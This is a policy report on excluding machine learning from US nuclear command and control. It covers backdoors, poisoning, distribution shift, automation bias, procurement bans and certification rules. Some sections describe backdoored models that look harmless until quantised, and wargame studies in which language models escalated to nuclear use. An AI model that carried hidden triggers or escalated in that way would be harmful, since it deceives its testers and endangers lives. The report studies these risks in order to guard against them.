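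A model's supplier could plant a backdoor in it, or an attacker could do so by compromising the supplier. Conventional software can also contain malicious code that reviewers miss, but they can at least read the source code, whereas NIST warns that buyers may be unable to find a backdoor in a model's weights. Some backdoors survive later safety training. Cryptographers have also described backdoors that would be mathematically undetectable, although nobody has yet shown that they are practical.

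One of NIST's examples concerns quantisation, in which engineers store a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on smaller computers. Researchers have produced language models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful once quantised. Satellites and mobile command posts have limited computing power, so their suppliers would have reason to quantise models. Testers would have to examine the exact version the military installs, and test again after each conversion.

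Buyers can defend against data poisoning by restricting access to the training data, recording where each item came from, and searching for examples that look unusual. The search works better when an attacker has poisoned a large share of the data than when there are only a few carefully made examples.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained model can fail without any attacker if the data it receives in use differs from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. In 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave a military example, drawn from a podcast interview about Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance images. Maven's developers had trained its image model mainly on material from the war in Afghanistan. When American forces used it to follow refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it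 performed poorly until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

Falcone points out that fixed-rule software also struggles with unforeseen situations. However, an engineer can often read a rule and work out where it will fail. ARI argues that a trained model's accuracy can drop sharply outside familiar conditions while the model still reports high confidence, so operators get no warning. ARI, which campaigns for legal limits on military AI, overstates this slightly, since engineers have methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs. Those methods are unreliable, though, and NIST cites a mathematical result that no method can always recognise unfamiliar inputs when they overlap with familiar ones.

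Developers fixed Maven's problem by collecting images of Ukraine, but they could not collect equivalent data for a nuclear attack. Sensors record missile tests and space launches, which help a model recognise a single launch. They have never recorded an attack by hundreds of missiles, possibly with decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions in the background. Tamburrini expects the shortage of launch data to reduce accuracy. Falcone uses software that detects cancer in medical scans to explain how a learning system improves, but hospitals regularly supply such software with confirmed cases, and nuclear warning systems have no comparable source of data.

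Developers can generate simulated attacks instead. These are good at revealing faults, such as a model missing a realistic simulated missile. Developers can also use them to compare two models on the same scenarios, or to check whether the software keeps up when hundreds of objects appear at once.

It is hard to prove that a model is reliable by testing it in simulation. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent tests, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million error-free tests, which a computer could run. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. If the simulator makes every missile plume slightly too regular, the model may learn to depend on that regularity, and tests from the same simulator will not expose the mistake. An adversary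 also has a strong incentive to attack in a way that the simulator's designers did not imagine.

Even an error rate of one in a million might be too high. If a warning network examined 1,000 heat sources a day, that rate would produce a false alarm about once every three years. No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so every alarm so far would have been false. Tamburrini points out that a system with good accuracy in tests can still make errors, and that in this field a single error could be catastrophic.

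Older warning software also lacks data from real attacks, but its simple rules rest on physical facts, such as the heat of a rocket engine, that engineers can check separately from the simulation.

### Verifying rules and verifying models

Formal verification suits small fixed-rule programs because engineers can write down exactly what the code should do. For a simple detector, the specification might be "raise an alert if and only if the signal stays above this level for three consecutive readings". A proof covers all readings, including those nobody thought to test.

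Nobody can write an equally complete specification for "recognise a missile". Developers use machine learning because they cannot write rules that distinguish missiles from everything else. They can try to prove a narrower claim about a trained model, that no change smaller than *ε* to a particular input *x* alters the label. Such a proof doesn't establish that the original label was correct, and it doesn't cover inputs that the developers have not checked.

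Even the narrower proof is difficult. According to NIST, early tools could verify only small neural networks. Later tools can handle larger ones, but they still require a lot of computation and support only a limited range of mathematical operations. For launch-order authentication, cryptography is a useful comparison because its designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. NIST says that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms.

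This comparison can overstate the advantages of conventional software. Formal proofs are very expensive, and NIST reports that even in fields such as aviation, engineers mainly use them where regulations require it. A large rule-based command system may contain millions of lines of code that nobody has proved correct. Written rules therefore have the greatest advantage in small, critical components, such as the one that checks a launch order, and the least in large software that combines intelligence from many sources.

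### AI attacks on conventional software

The restriction would not stop a rival from attacking with machine learning. In a scenario that Avin and Amadae describe, one country first collects procurement records, budgets and trade data, then uses machine learning to sort through them and learn which hardware and software another country has installed. It may even try to become a supplier. If it has the source code, it can search for patterns that often indicate mistakes. If it has only the finished program, it must first reconstruct how the program works. If it can only submit inputs and observe outputs, it can automatically test huge numbers of combinations.

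Tamburrini wrote in 2023 that cyberattacks had traditionally required skilled people to find the vulnerabilities, build the tools, explore the target network and control the systems they had entered. Their time limited the speed and number of attacks. He expected machine learning to loosen this limit, and AI systems have since become much more capable at this kind of work. He also noted that the American nuclear complex uses some commercial hardware and software, which attackers can buy and study.

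An AI system that gets better at attacking ordinary networks does not automatically gain access to nuclear ones. Tests on simulated company networks measure how well an AI system finds weaknesses and moves between machines it can reach. To attack a system with no outside connection, an attacker must first find a way in, for example through a supplier, a maintenance laptop or a person with access. AI can help prepare each of these routes, and it can search a stolen copy of the software for flaws without touching the real network, but it cannot send commands to a machine that no signal reaches. Isolation is also incomplete, because warning systems need sensor data and all software eventually needs updates.

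The growth of AI-assisted attack therefore mainly strengthens the 2019 proposal's case for isolating systems, securing suppliers and limiting the amount of software, whether or not that software uses machine learning. Tamburrini cites the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin, who recommends that the military moderate its demand for new computing functions in nuclear modernisation. It is less clear what AI-assisted attack implies for trained models in particular. AI makes their extra weaknesses easier to find, but defenders could also use it to find and repair flaws before an attacker does.

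### How secure is the software without machine learning?

One objection to the restriction is that conventional military software is already so insecure that removing machine learning would make little difference. The best-known public evidence of this insecurity comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Avin and Amadae cite its 2018 audit, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*.

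GAO reviewed security tests of weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. The Department of Defense's own testers had routinely found vulnerabilities that could stop a system from carrying out its mission. Using fairly simple tools, they took control of systems and mostly escaped notice, partly because of basic faults such as poor passwords and unencrypted communications. Programme officials still told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

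The audit only partly supports the objection. GAO did not name the programmes, so the public cannot tell whether any belonged to NC3. Avin and Amadae also believe that awareness of the threat has led to much better security in the core nuclear systems. The tests covered new, heavily networked weapons, so they provide little evidence about decades-old nuclear equipment with few connections, which may be safer from remote attack although it is harder to maintain.

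The Department's failure to fix weak passwords and unencrypted links was a management failure, because engineers know how to fix them. Engineers do not yet know how to make a trained model reliably resistant to adversarial examples without unacceptable trade-offs, or how to be sure that a purchased model has no backdoor. This is a reason to exclude such models even from a system with other faults. But attackers usually take the easiest route, so excluding machine learning will add little protection as long as a weak password gives them control of the system.

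## Is a human in the loop enough without a restriction?

The main alternative to the restriction is to allow machine learning in warning and decision support but require a person to take or approve any decision to use nuclear weapons. Specialists call this keeping a human in the loop. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some version of it. If people reliably caught the software's mistakes, a state could get most of the benefits of machine learning with little of the danger, and the restriction would sacrifice those benefits for little added safety.

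### The case for relying on human control

In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning and detection. He would reserve for the president only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Human control matters most at the launch decision, because officers can question a warning or ask for more evidence, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A rule that protects this control prevents the worst failure, in which a machine starts a nuclear war by itself. Before the launch decision, officers have minutes to make sense of data from many sensors. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for sensor readings that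 indicate a malfunction. Malfunctions have caused several nuclear false alarms, including the one in 1980, so a tool that recognised them would reduce a known danger.

Keeping software out of a decision does not make the decision safe, because people also make mistakes when their equipment is right. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Aegis was conventional software, so the case supports computer assistance in general, not machine learning in particular.

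All of this assumes that the person deciding can tell when the software is wrong and has the time and authority to act on that.

### How software shapes a decision it does not make

Suppose sensors and analysts produce 400 reports during one hour of a crisis, and software selects 20 for the commander. The commander can reject any of the 20. But if a report that a sensor is broken is among the other 380, the commander cannot take it into account. Requiring a human to approve every recommendation would not solve this, because the software never made a recommendation about the missing report.

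Ranking has a similar effect. If a display lists three military options, an adviser with a few minutes to brief the president will probably start at the top, and may never think of a fourth. The ranking may also be partly arbitrary. When Jensen and colleagues asked language models arms-control questions with two possible answers, they shuffled the answers each time, so position should not have mattered. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, still chose whichever answer came second 65 per cent of the time.

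Software can also make weak evidence look strong. "Missile, 97 per cent" is more persuasive than "possible missile", even if the percentage is only the model's internal score and the model has never processed data from a real attack. Once an analyst has put that score into words for a briefing, the president cannot tell where it came from.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, thinks leaders may not know that AI has influenced them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that much of this influence will come from outside NC3, through intelligence systems, conventional sensors and language models that analysts use for other work. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He does not want to stop adoption, and he accepts that AI could improve early warning. Disclosure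 would help before a crisis, when officials can still examine a model's record, but Shanahan concedes that there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence once a missile is in flight.

*The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto 2026) calls the phrase "decision support" "dangerously misleading." Getto points to conventional targeting, where an officer who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day cannot deliberate about any of them. The comparison fits nuclear warning poorly, because serious alarms are rare. Warning officers may never see a real attack, so they cannot learn from experience when to trust the software.

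### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre near Moscow, decided that the system had malfunctioned. Getto writes that Petrov did not report the alert to his superiors, but Petrov said in later interviews that he telephoned them and told them it was a false alarm. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

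Petrov gave several reasons for his doubts. He knew Oko was new and did not fully trust it. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars, which should have detected any missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. He also said he had been far from certain.

Petrov's case is the best-known example of a human in the loop preventing a disaster, and it shows that he needed more than the authority to say no. He had an independent source of evidence, an idea of what a real attack would look like, and a distrust of the equipment. Better equipment would have removed that distrust. Getto asks what Petrov would have done if a modern system had shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

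The case offers only limited support for the restriction. Oko did not use machine learning, so the restriction would not have prevented the alarm. A model trained on examples of reflected sunlight might have recognised the problem. And one officer's good judgement on one night is weak evidence of how often other officers would have made the same choice.

### Why most alarms could be false even with a good sensor

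Petrov's reasoning can be put in numbers. The inputs below are invented for illustration, and nobody outside the military knows the true ones. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000,000, *d* is 99 per cent and *f* is 1 in 10,000. Over 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be real.

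Suppose that machine learning cuts false alarms tenfold, to about 1,000. Then 99 of 1,099 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real. This is a large improvement, but more than nine in ten alarms would still be false.

How much the better sensor helps depends on how much the operators trust its alarms. Some extra trust is justified, since an alarm is now nine times as likely to be real. But suppose operators wrongly accepted 1 per cent of false alarms from the old system. If they accept 10 per cent from the new one, they will act on as many false alarms as before. If they accept more than that, the better sensor will have made the arrangement more dangerous.

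The same formula shows what else affects the answer.

| Invented case | Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| Better sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 9% |
| Original sensor, severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |
| Two original sensors that must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000,000 | 99% |

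An alarm that officers should doubt on a calm day is probably real in a severe crisis, even if it comes from the same sensor. The officer's view of the political situation therefore matters as much as the sensor, and decision support can cause harm in a less obvious way by distorting that view. If a language model's summaries of foreign news exaggerated the tension, officers might mistake a calm day for a crisis and believe an alarm they should have doubted.

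The last row assumes that the two sensors fail independently, which is optimistic, because one software error or unusual event could affect both. It also assumes that officers ignore any alarm that only one sensor raises, so the pair misses about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent. Even so, adding a second independent source helps far more in this example than a tenfold improvement in one sensor. A human check is valuable for the same reason, but it loses that value if the person's only information comes from the system being checked.

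### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that established practice had also encouraged crews to default to the automated settings.

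Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice from AI in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

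Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These rates include changes that followed correct advice, so they measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

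Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results on the easier rounds with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In these rounds, participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice from AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group, though the totals appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, 8.3 per cent of the cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the survey group's changed to match it.

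Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers appear to have counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer.

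The cadets' results are encouraging for those who would rely on trained officers, but training may not explain them. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The experiment may also understate the problem, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while a warning officer usually starts from what the system has already reported. It also could not measure what happens when the software fails to raise an alert when it should.

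An 8 per cent chance of following a wrong recommendation would be alarming if one person decided alone. If three officers each had that chance and judged independently, all three would accept about one wrong warning in 2,000. In practice they would look at the same display under the same pressure, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

More accurate software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is the danger in the base-rate example, where operators come to trust the system after thousands of correct results on ordinary days, and then also trust it when it raises a critical alarm.

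### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also studied the advice itself by asking language models to make decisions in invented crises. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models that are now several generations old run imaginary nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

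The best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

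At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because a model deliberately chose it and twice by accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may behave very differently in another, which is a problem for anyone certifying such a model for use in a crisis.

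The 95 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of what a model would do in a real command centre. The game's rules generally gave territory to the side that chose the more extreme action, and a large enough gain won the game. In some scenarios, the attacker was also told that the opportunity might not come again. No humans played under the same rules, so we cannot know whether they would have been more careful. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with different scenarios.

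Jensen and colleagues obtained very different results by asking models single questions. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, although the rate of nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 per cent.

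Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games. Games last many turns and so offer more opportunities for nuclear use, but this explains only part of the gap. A 2 per cent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and 16 turns is roughly the average length. Much of the difference must come from the rules, the scenarios and the opponent.

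For decision support, the more useful finding is that the answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who saw one answer could not tell that another run might have produced a different one. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that the language mattered too, with some models recommending a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

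A military that fielded one of these models would add its own instructions, documents and tests, and people would read the output. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human responses to compare with the models' answers, and they present their results as tendencies, not as predictions about fielded systems. The studies are also not evidence about models that classify missile tracks, which do not choose between war and peace.

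### Could machine learning slow escalation or catch human error?

The simulations contain some evidence of restraint. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. An adviser like that might calm an angry leader. But GPT-5.2 lost all its no-deadline games against the other models, and it showed less restraint when time was short, as it would be during a missile attack.

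Recent military experience also casts doubt on advocates' hope that AI will give leaders more time. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used the system to strike faster. Missile warning may be different, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline and the president could spend any processing time saved by software on thinking. In a slower crisis, leaders would not necessarily use the time this way.

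There is little direct evidence that machine learning prevents mistakes in nuclear warning. The uses Agahi describes are proposals or software in development, without published results. The Vincennes case shows that a crew can make a mistake by ignoring a correct system, but it does not show how often a machine-learning system would be correct in a nuclear crisis.

Officers could limit automation bias and keep some of the software's benefit by recording their own assessment first, from sensor data that no model had filtered, and only then looking at the software's assessment. The software could catch an oversight, and the officers would have their own view to check it against. The experiments suggest that some officers would still abandon a correct answer. Avin and Amadae would forbid even this arrangement, since they exclude machine learning from crisis assessment altogether.

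The restriction would not make human judgement reliable either. The Patriot crews and Petrov all used systems designed before modern machine learning, and the crews still trusted theirs too much. With or without the restriction, officers would need independent evidence, practice in disagreeing with their equipment's output, and enough time to do so. The restriction would spare them from also having to judge a model whose errors even its developers cannot fully predict.

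## Which procurement tools can exclude a technology, and have they worked?

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018, Congress barred the Department of Defense from buying equipment for its nuclear mission that relied on parts from Huawei or ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. This ban is the closest precedent for Avin and Amadae's 2019 proposal, because it applies to the same command systems and the same purchasing officials enforce it. But the proposal would exclude a way of making software rather than named companies.

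### Seven tools for excluding a technology

The table lists the main American tools, roughly in the order in which they affect a purchase.

| Tool | Who applies it | When | How it takes effect | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory purchase ban | Congress writes it, contracting officers apply it | Before award or renewal | No contract for a banned product | Whoever the statute names |
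| Limit on funds | Congress | Annual budget | Officials cannot spend the money until they meet a condition | Congress, or an official it names |
| Source exclusion | Secretary of Defense or of a military department | Choice of supplier | The supplier loses the contract or subcontract | The same officials |
| Contract clause | Contracting officer | Throughout the contract | The supplier must comply and bind its subcontractors | The Department, unless a statute requires the clause |
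| Security authorisation | Official responsible for the system's cyber risk | Before use and at later reviews | The system cannot run without approval | The same official, by accepting the risk |
| Independent testing | Testers outside the development team | During development and before fielding | Failures go to the officials who approve the system | Those officials |
| Nuclear certification | In the Air Force, its Safety Center | Before fielding and after changes | Only certified versions enter service | The Safety Center, by approving a deviation |

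Congress can limit funds quickly, but such limits are narrow. For example, section 1509 of the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act restricts money for an effort to link the command systems of all the services until the Secretary of Defense provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Such limits usually apply to one year's money, so Congress would have to keep renewing one that excluded machine learning.

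The power to exclude a source is stronger but has a different purpose. The current rules are in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July order that replaced part of the purchasing regulations. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can exclude a supplier of information technology for command and control, intelligence or weapons. They must first obtain a risk assessment and a joint recommendation from senior officials, find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. They may keep their reasons secret, in which case the supplier cannot challenge the decision through a bid protest.

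This power covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. It would suit a case where officials suspected a supplier of planting a backdoor in a model. An honest supplier whose model is merely unpredictable does not fit the definition, and excluding that supplier would not stop another from offering a similar model.

Security authorisation depends heavily on the judgement of one official, who could reject a warning system because it contains a trained model even if a colleague accepted the same model elsewhere. Congress also wants faster decisions, and section 1521 of the 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for authorising cloud-hosted software.

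Independent testers find faults, but officials can dismiss their results, as some did in the 2018 GAO audit. Section 1507 of the 2026 act protects some of the testers. The Secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses.

### The ban on Huawei and ZTE in nuclear systems

Section 1656 of the 2018 act bars the Department from buying any equipment, system or service for nuclear deterrence or homeland defence that uses covered telecommunications equipment, or extending a contract for one (Federal Register, 2019). The covered missions listed in the regulations include NC3, missile attack assessment and ballistic missile defence.

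Equipment is covered if it comes from Huawei, ZTE or one of their subsidiaries or affiliates. It is also covered if the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes that its maker is owned or controlled by, or "otherwise connected to", the Chinese or Russian government. The ban applies only if the system uses the equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as "critical technology". A Huawei router that carried a radar's warning data would clearly be essential, but one that served only the site's visitor Wi-Fi might not be.

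Three standard texts put the ban into practice. In an annual declaration (252.204-7016), a company states whether it provides covered equipment to the government. If it does, it must state in each offer whether it will supply such equipment under that contract (252.204-7017). If the answer is yes, it must give details, and the contracting officer cannot award the contract without a waiver. The third text (252.204-7018), a clause in the contract itself, gives a contractor that later discovers covered equipment three business days to report it and 30 to report what it has done about it.

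Subcontractors at every level have the same duty to report. In its final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2021), the Department of Defense rejected a request to limit this duty to formal subcontracts, because the statute makes no exception for other supply agreements. The rule also covers small purchases and ordinary commercial products.

Companies make the declaration even when they bid for work with no nuclear connection. The Department gave national security as the reason, presumably because requiring the declaration only for nuclear contracts would reveal which ones they were. Officials would face the same choice with a machine-learning clause. They could impose it on every military supplier, most of which have nothing to do with NC3, or use it selectively, which could reveal which contracts are sensitive.

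The waiver is unusually strict. The Secretary can grant one case by case, for a single one-year period. The Secretary must find that it serves national security and certify to Congress that safeguards will guarantee the mission and that the Department is removing the equipment. A waiver therefore gives a programme time to replace a banned part but does not allow the programme to keep it. A rule excluding machine learning could include the same kind of waiver if a replacement existed.

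### Evidence on compliance and cost

It is hard to tell how well the ban has worked. The Department estimated in 2021 that about 211,500 companies, including about 146,000 small businesses, would have to make the annual declaration. It expected roughly 4,400 companies to answer yes and 443 to disclose covered equipment in an offer, but admitted that it had no factual basis for the percentages behind these two figures. They therefore do not show how much Huawei or ZTE equipment was in the supply chain. Independent evidence seems scarce, and much of the evidence on nuclear systems would be classified.

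The companies that commented on the rule identified some likely gaps. They asked what made a component "substantial or essential" and what "otherwise connected to" a government meant. The Department declined to define either phrase because Congress had not done so. The companies also asked for a list of Huawei's and ZTE's affiliates, but officials replied that the statute did not task the Secretary with maintaining one.

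Enforcement begins with suppliers' own declarations. If a company declares that it does not provide covered equipment, the contracting officer may rely on that declaration unless there is an independent reason to doubt it. A supplier that has not checked its subcontractors could make a false declaration in good faith.

Section 889 of the fiscal year 2019 act extended this approach to the whole federal government. According to *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA*, it covers Huawei and ZTE equipment and certain uses of video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from the other Chinese companies Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It has the same test for a substantial or essential component and its own waiver, and it applies alongside the nuclear ban. A supplier therefore cannot simply move a banned router from a nuclear contract to another agency's, but the same phrases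 remain open to interpretation.

The two laws show that Congress can impose an exclusion on a very large supply chain. There is much less evidence that they led to the equipment's removal, or of what removal cost.

### How nuclear certification treats software

Nuclear certification covers the software's internal design. The published standard for Air Force weapons is the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended August 2022). None of its design requirements mentions machine learning, but several would be hard for a trained model to meet.

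The manual mainly covers critical signals, the actions or messages that help ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. Entering the code that unlocks a warhead produces a critical signal, and so does igniting a missile's motors. A signal that readies a weapon must start with a deliberate act by an authorised person. Before a launch or release, the software must receive two distinct human affirmations that the operator could not give by accident. The programme office must trace each critical signal from the person to the weapon and record how every component along the way could affect it.

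By contrast, the rules require the software to cancel the signal and try to make the weapon safe, without waiting for further orders, if it detects a serious fault or the operator withdraws consent. Taken literally, the 2019 proposal's "no autonomy" would forbid this safeguard.

Software that creates, alters or validates a critical signal must go through a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. An organisation with no managerial, financial or technical ties to the developer checks that the program does what it should and nothing else. Its staff look for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes. They do not tell the developer how they test, and the developer cannot hire them for the same programme for at least three years. At the end, they rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with what the developer delivered.

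Suppose a contractor put a trained neural network, whose weights no longer change, into a launch-control computer to check the launch signal before passing it on. The table compares this network with some of the manual's requirements. The judgements in the right-hand column are inferences, since the Air Force has not published a ruling on such a case.

| Requirement | Would the network pass? |
|---|---|
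| Code in Ada, C or C++, compiled in advance | Probably, because engineers can convert a trained network to C |
| No code that modifies itself | Probably, unless the network kept learning in service |
| No random or variable order of execution, where the software cancels signals or makes the weapon safe | Probably, on a simple processor |
| Source code that reviewers can understand and easily audit | Doubtful, because the learned numbers are unreadable |
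| Safety requirements traceable to the smallest unit of software | Probably not |
| Proof that the software performs only authorised functions | Probably not, except for a very small network |

The ban on variable execution would still allow a neural network with fixed weights if the computer does the calculations in a fixed order, because the same input then always gives the same output. It would exclude software that selects its outputs at random, as many chatbots do. The ban applies only to software that cancels critical signals or makes the weapon safe.

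Traceability is a much bigger obstacle. A reviewer can trace a written rule to a safety requirement, but cannot do this for any one of the thousands of numbers in a neural network. The contractor could not avoid the problem by submitting only the short program that runs the network, because the manual's definition of software includes parameters and data files that affect how a weapon operates.

These requirements probably keep most machine learning away from critical signals, but a developer could still use it to produce a small decision tree and write the tree out as 20 readable rules. Reviewers could audit the rules and might accept them if the developer could justify each one. Developers could also use an AI system to write ordinary code. The manual permits automatically generated code that reviewers can audit, and most of the tools that generate it need no certification. A programme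 office that cannot meet a requirement can apply for a deviation.

The rules may also change. In June 2025 the Air Force's safety staff were rewriting the manual and expected to publish the new edition later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), but the 2022 edition still seemed to be in force in July 2026. The new edition could exclude trained models by name or set conditions for certifying them.

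### Systems outside nuclear certification

The software manual covers the last part of the path from warning to order, where a contractor has the least reason to propose machine learning. It applies to software that handles data for targeting, arming, launching, authorising or monitoring a weapon. Software that detects missiles or shows a president the options does none of these things. Warning systems go through other testing and certification, but the manual's requirements for traceable, readable code do not appear to apply to them.

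A shared communications satellite would also be mostly outside the manual. The Air Force considers that a component has no effect on the safety of an encrypted signal if it only relays the signal and cannot read or usefully alter it. This is sensible for preventing an unauthorised launch, but it does nothing to ensure that a genuine order arrives, because the manual generally treats a lost launch signal as a reliability problem rather than a safety one. The manual therefore covers the "never" half of the always/never requirement much better than the "always" half.

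The Air Force also exempts aircraft mission-planning software, on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. A planner could therefore use a trained model to choose the route and the targets. A crew member who typed in the results would satisfy the requirement for human intent, even if neither person could judge the model's choices.

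Cryptographic software supplied by the National Security Agency and software in the Department of Energy's own equipment are also exempt, because those agencies certify it themselves. In storage and maintenance facilities, some commercial software is exempt if it has been on the market for at least five years. A companion manual, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN 91-118* (2020), treats unmodified, general-purpose commercial equipment as already certified, but officials must approve software changes that could affect its main functions. The manual's references to steering, braking and load-bearing suggest that officials had vehicles and lifting gear in mind.

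Of the five example components, only launch-order authentication is close to the manual's main concern. The manual would cover the maintenance-prediction tool only if technicians used it to test critical parts before installing them. To use certification as the main barrier to machine learning, the Department would have to extend similar rules to warning and decision support. That would be a large undertaking because these systems contain far more code than a device that checks a launch signal.

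### AI security rules and the ban on DeepSeek

Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 act orders the Department to develop security requirements for the AI and machine-learning systems it buys. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), these requirements must address adversarial tampering, data theft, and risks from the workforce and the supply chain. Section 1512 requires a wider policy for all the AI the Department uses, including protection against data poisoning and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions).

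Both sections are written on the assumption that the Department will buy machine learning, and are meant to make it more secure. How much they exclude will depend on the wording. Hardly any current model would qualify if suppliers had to prove that it resists adversarial examples, but nearly all models might if suppliers only had to take reasonable precautions.

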